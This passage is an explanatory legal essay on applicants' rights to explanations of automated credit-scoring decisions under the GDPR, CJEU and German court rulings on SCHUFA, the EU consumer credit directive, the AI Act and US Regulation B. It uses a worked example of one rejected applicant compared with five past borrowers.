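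Article 15 entitles N to a copy of the data the lender holds about N. If Article 22 covers the decision, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles N to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

The word "solely" used to leave a gap in who had to explain a decision. Suppose a credit agency estimated N's chance of repaying at 0.33, and the lender refused anyone below 0.5. The agency could say it only supplied the number, and the lender could say it didn't calculate it. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes how German banks and SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency, sent rejected customers back and forth in this way.

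The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed that gap in a case about SCHUFA, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The duties under Article 22 therefore apply to the agency as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

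If a loan officer seriously considers N's whole file and treats the estimate as only one factor among several, the decision probably falls outside Article 22. An officer who approves whatever the software recommends is unlikely to take the decision outside the article.

### Why a complex formula is not enough

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too poor. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

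A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were treated as the same. The court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data to reach its result.

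Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. CK had to be able to understand the explanation, because its purpose was to let her give her view and contest the decision. Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her which of her data it used, however complex its system was. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, one showing how far different data would have changed the result. The company also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable one it had shown her.

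The judgment doesn't rule out simple formulas. Under the cut-off rule, "we require an income of 28 thousand and yours is 26" is both the formula and a good explanation. Under the three-neighbour rule, with income divided by ten, the lender could write:

> We compared your income and missed payments with those of earlier borrowers, counting a difference of one missed payment the same as a difference of ten thousand in income. One of the three most similar borrowers repaid, and we lend only if more than half did. We would have approved your application if you had earned more than 28 thousand or missed one fewer payment.

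The last sentence might be enough without the others, if the lender also made clear which data it used. But a lender using the cut-off rule would give almost the same sentence about income, so N can't learn from a counterfactual whether the lender compared N with anybody. The first three sentences show that it did, and a lender that uses neighbours should probably include them, because the comparison is the procedure it applied.

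The CJEU also mentions European guidelines that call for "real, tangible examples" to make the consequences of automated processing understandable. These examples need not be the past cases behind a decision.

### Other people's data and trade secrets

One of the Vienna expert's requests came close to asking for past cases. To let CK check the explanation, Dun & Bradstreet would have had to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have looked for people with similar data but better scores, much as van Woerkom and colleagues looked for conflicts in the COMPAS scores. The list would have shown how the company scored other people, but not whether they paid their bills or whether their records were used to build the model.

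Such a list contains other people's personal data, and the company may regard its scoring rule as a trade secret. The CJEU did not order Dun & Bradstreet to give CK the list. It held that a company objecting on either ground must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing rights. A court can allow the other side to see all, part or none of it. The GDPR therefore did not permit an Austrian provision that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

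In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) let SCHUFA keep its scoring formula secret. Since the 2025 judgment, a company can still protect its formula, but it can't decide alone that an explanation would reveal too much.

If N asks for the files of D, E and C, the lender can object that they contain other people's data. The lender would then have to show the files to the authority or court if the explanation owed to N includes them. N has a right to know how the lender used N's data, but it is unclear whether three other people's figures count as relevant information about that. The argument for including them is strongest when there is a computation link, because without them N can't check that the comparison took place as described. It is much weaker under the cut-off rule, because the lender refused N without looking anybody up.

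### Proving that a score led to a refusal

Under the SCHUFA judgment of 2023, rejected applicants had to show that a company had relied heavily on the score, but only the company knew how it had reached its decision. The BGH addressed this problem on 21 October 2026, in four cases brought by people who had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores.

The credit agency SCHUFA had given the claimants tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities of payment, and had referred them to its website for further information, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026). In 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose more, including the weight of the most important criteria. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) overturned these orders and sent the cases back because the Dresden judges had not established whether the scores had strongly influenced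 any decision about a contract.

The plaintiffs have to prove that influence, but the BGH made this much easier. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), they need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at about the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. Some other higher regional courts had required more proof. The BGH also found the answers from 2023 inadequate, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026), so SCHUFA will have to explain more if the plaintiffs succeed in Dresden.

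Hubrig writes that the presumption reverses the burden of proof. That may go slightly too far, since SCHUFA can weaken the presumption with other evidence, as *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) points out. Suppose an agency sent N's score to the lender on a Monday and the lender refused the loan on Tuesday. N could prove this with the refusal letter and the agency's copy of N's data, which can show who received which score and when. The agency might reply that the lender refuses everyone with an income below 28, whatever their score.

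The court asks whether the score affected the refusal, and N has to show that it did. An influence link is also causal, but it connects C's default to the score, and no presumption helps N to prove that connection.

Hubrig, a lawyer who advises the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, objects that people can now see how the criteria are weighted only after someone has turned them down. Hubrig argues that the right of access should let citizens examine a system before it excludes them, rather than only help them limit the damage. The objection has some force, because N might want to know how much a missed payment matters before applying for a mortgage. However, the wording of Article 15(1)(h) supports the BGH, since it ties the right to the decisions covered by Article 22. The phrase "at least in those cases" leaves room for a broader reading, but the CJEU said the main purpose of the information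 is to help people contest a decision. People can still get a copy of their data at any time, so they can correct a false record before it leads a lender to turn them down.

### SCHUFA's change from 250 inputs to 12

SCHUFA has meanwhile simplified its score. The old score used more than 250 criteria. According to slides by Blasek (2025), people who asked about it learned roughly which statistical method SCHUFA used and received figures such as a base score of 99.62%, but not which facts counted or how much. SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026. Huertas (2026), in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, calls this one of the most significant changes to German consumer credit scoring in recent years. The new score runs from 100 to 999 points and uses 12 criteria, as t3n reports in *BGH-Urteil zum Schufa-Score* (2026). They include the age of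 a person's oldest bank contract and oldest credit card, and any payment problems. SCHUFA plans to retire the old score completely by the end of 2028.

A score like this, calculated by a simple rule, can make a company accountable without reference to past cases. Suppose the lender gives 10 points for each thousand of income, subtracts 50 for each missed payment and approves anyone with at least 200. N gets 260 − 100 = 160, and can check the sum and work out that an income of 30 thousand, or one fewer missed payment, would have been enough. This is easier to contest than a comparison with D, E and C, and it doesn't reveal anyone else's data.

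N can't check whether 50 is the right penalty, though. Penalties of 50 and 25 both fit the five past loans. With a penalty of 50, A, B and E score 400, 250 and 250, while C and D score 110 and 120. With a penalty of 25, A, B and E score 400, 275 and 300, while C and D score 185 and 170, but N would score 210 and get the loan. A person who can recompute a score can detect a mistake in applying the rule, but needs the past cases to find out whether the data support the rule.

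The German consumer federation's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) deals with complaints about the new score's transparency. Simple criteria don't remove the need for old records. In July 2026, German journalists revealed that SCHUFA keeps a second collection of "historical" data. SCHUFA told the news agency dpa that the records go back up to ten years and that 68 million was a realistic figure for the number of people covered (*Schufa speichert historische Daten von Verbrauchern*). It said it needs the data to check new ways of calculating risk and uses them only for testing and control.

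*Schufa speichert alte Datensätze über Millionen von Menschen* reports that people who asked SCHUFA for a copy of their data did not see these records. Ruth Janal, a law professor at Bayreuth, accepted that testing a score might justify keeping some old data, but thought a much smaller set would be enough. The data protection authority in Hesse had been examining the practice for more than a year. Hubrig writes that SCHUFA announced in October that it would also give people information about the archive. Until then, even someone who knew all 12 criteria might not know that SCHUFA was using their long-settled debts to test how it scored others.

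### Consumer credit rules from November 2026

New German rules on credit scoring, in section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, take effect on 20 November 2026. Reuters reports that SCHUFA will have to explain its methods transparently, whether or not a person has suffered harm. Hubrig expects little change, because the section follows the GDPR closely and so also applies only when a score is decisive. Both may be right if the section doesn't mention harm but courts still treat it as a condition.

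The directive itself, number 2023/2225, applies across the EU from the same date. Article 18 covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data. Because it does not require the decision to be solely automated, it covers N even if a loan officer made the final decision. N can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. N can also express a view and ask for a review. If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell N without delay about the automated processing and the right to a human assessment. The first letter might be:

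> We have refused your application. Our assessment of your creditworthiness involved automated processing. You can ask a member of our staff to explain the assessment. You can also tell us if you disagree with it and ask us to review our decision. You can contest the decision by writing to the address below.

If N asks, a staff member could give the explanation drafted for the GDPR, adding how much the estimate influenced the officer and how it might be wrong. Explaining the possible error would matter a good deal because the estimate is based on only five past borrowers.

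### Training data, logs and explanations under the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with certain uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, as AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

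Article 10 concerns the training data. Whoever develops the system must manage such matters as where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what biases they may contain and what is missing. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A lender that built its own model would have to consider what its files leave out, but it would not have to write to N about this. An internal note might read:

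> Files A to E come from our own loan accounts. "Defaulted" and "repaid" are recorded outcomes. We have no outcomes for applicants we refused, and five cases are too few to represent future applicants.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Its detailed list of what to log applies only to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the database searched and the input that produced a match. A credit system's log entry for N could contain the date, the model version, N's figures and the estimate of 0.33. The article does not expressly require the entry to name D, E and C.

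Companies must generally keep these logs for at least six months, and other laws can require longer. If N appeals after a year, the lender may already have deleted the log unless another rule required keeping it.

The OECD principle is broader than either article, because it covers data and decisions alike over the whole life of an AI system, subject to what suits the context and the state of the art. A record link would usually satisfy it, so a lender that followed it could tell N:

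> We have kept the versions of the data and model behind your refusal, and we can use them to answer your questions.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives N a right to an explanation from the lender as the user of a high-risk system. N must be able to learn what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article covers decisions taken on the basis of the system's output, including those in which a person had the last word. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR and the consumer credit directive may leave it little to do in lending. It could matter more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected with the help of software. For N, the lender might write:

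> Our software estimated your chance of repaying at 33%. A loan officer considered the estimate and decided to refuse the loan. The main elements of the decision were your two missed payments and your income of 26 thousand.

It is less clear whether the EU also postponed Article 86. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by Kennedys, describes the Commission's original proposal as a delay to Chapter III of the Act, which contains Articles 10 and 12. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If the final law limited the delay to Chapter III, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But Chapter III also contains the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. Until a court or the Commission settles this, N would do better to rely on the GDPR and the directive.

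### Specific reasons in the United States

Under Regulation B, an American lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It must give the principal reasons, and they must accurately describe the factors it considered. It is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

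According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so N would learn less about procedure than under the GDPR. The lender must generally keep a consumer's application and the information it used for 25 months after notifying the applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, published two circulars about algorithms. In 2022, it said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex for the lender to identify them. In 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest item from its sample list if that item doesn't describe the real reason. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of either circular before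 relying on it. Withdrawal would not remove N's right to specific reasons, which comes from the statute and the regulation.

Past applicants can help to determine which reasons N receives. The commentary allows a lender with a points system to compare N's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. With 10 points per thousand of income and a penalty of 50 per missed payment, the closest to the pass mark of 200 are B and E, with 250 each. They average 325 points for income and −75 for missed payments. N has 260 and −100, so N falls short by 65 points on income and 25 on missed payments. The lender would put income first:

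> We have refused your application. The principal reasons are your income and your two missed payments.

The commentary also permits lenders to compare an applicant with the average of all applicants. Compared with the average of A to E, N is 46 points short on income and 20 points short on missed payments, so the two factors stay in the same order. With other numbers, the two methods could give different principal reasons for the same refusal, and N would not know which group the lender had used.

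A lender that used the three-neighbour rule could not just send N the files of D, E and C. "You resemble borrowers who defaulted" identifies no factor, so it would probably fail for the same reason as "you didn't reach a qualifying score". The lender would have to work out which facts about N made those three borrowers the closest matches, and give those facts as its reasons.
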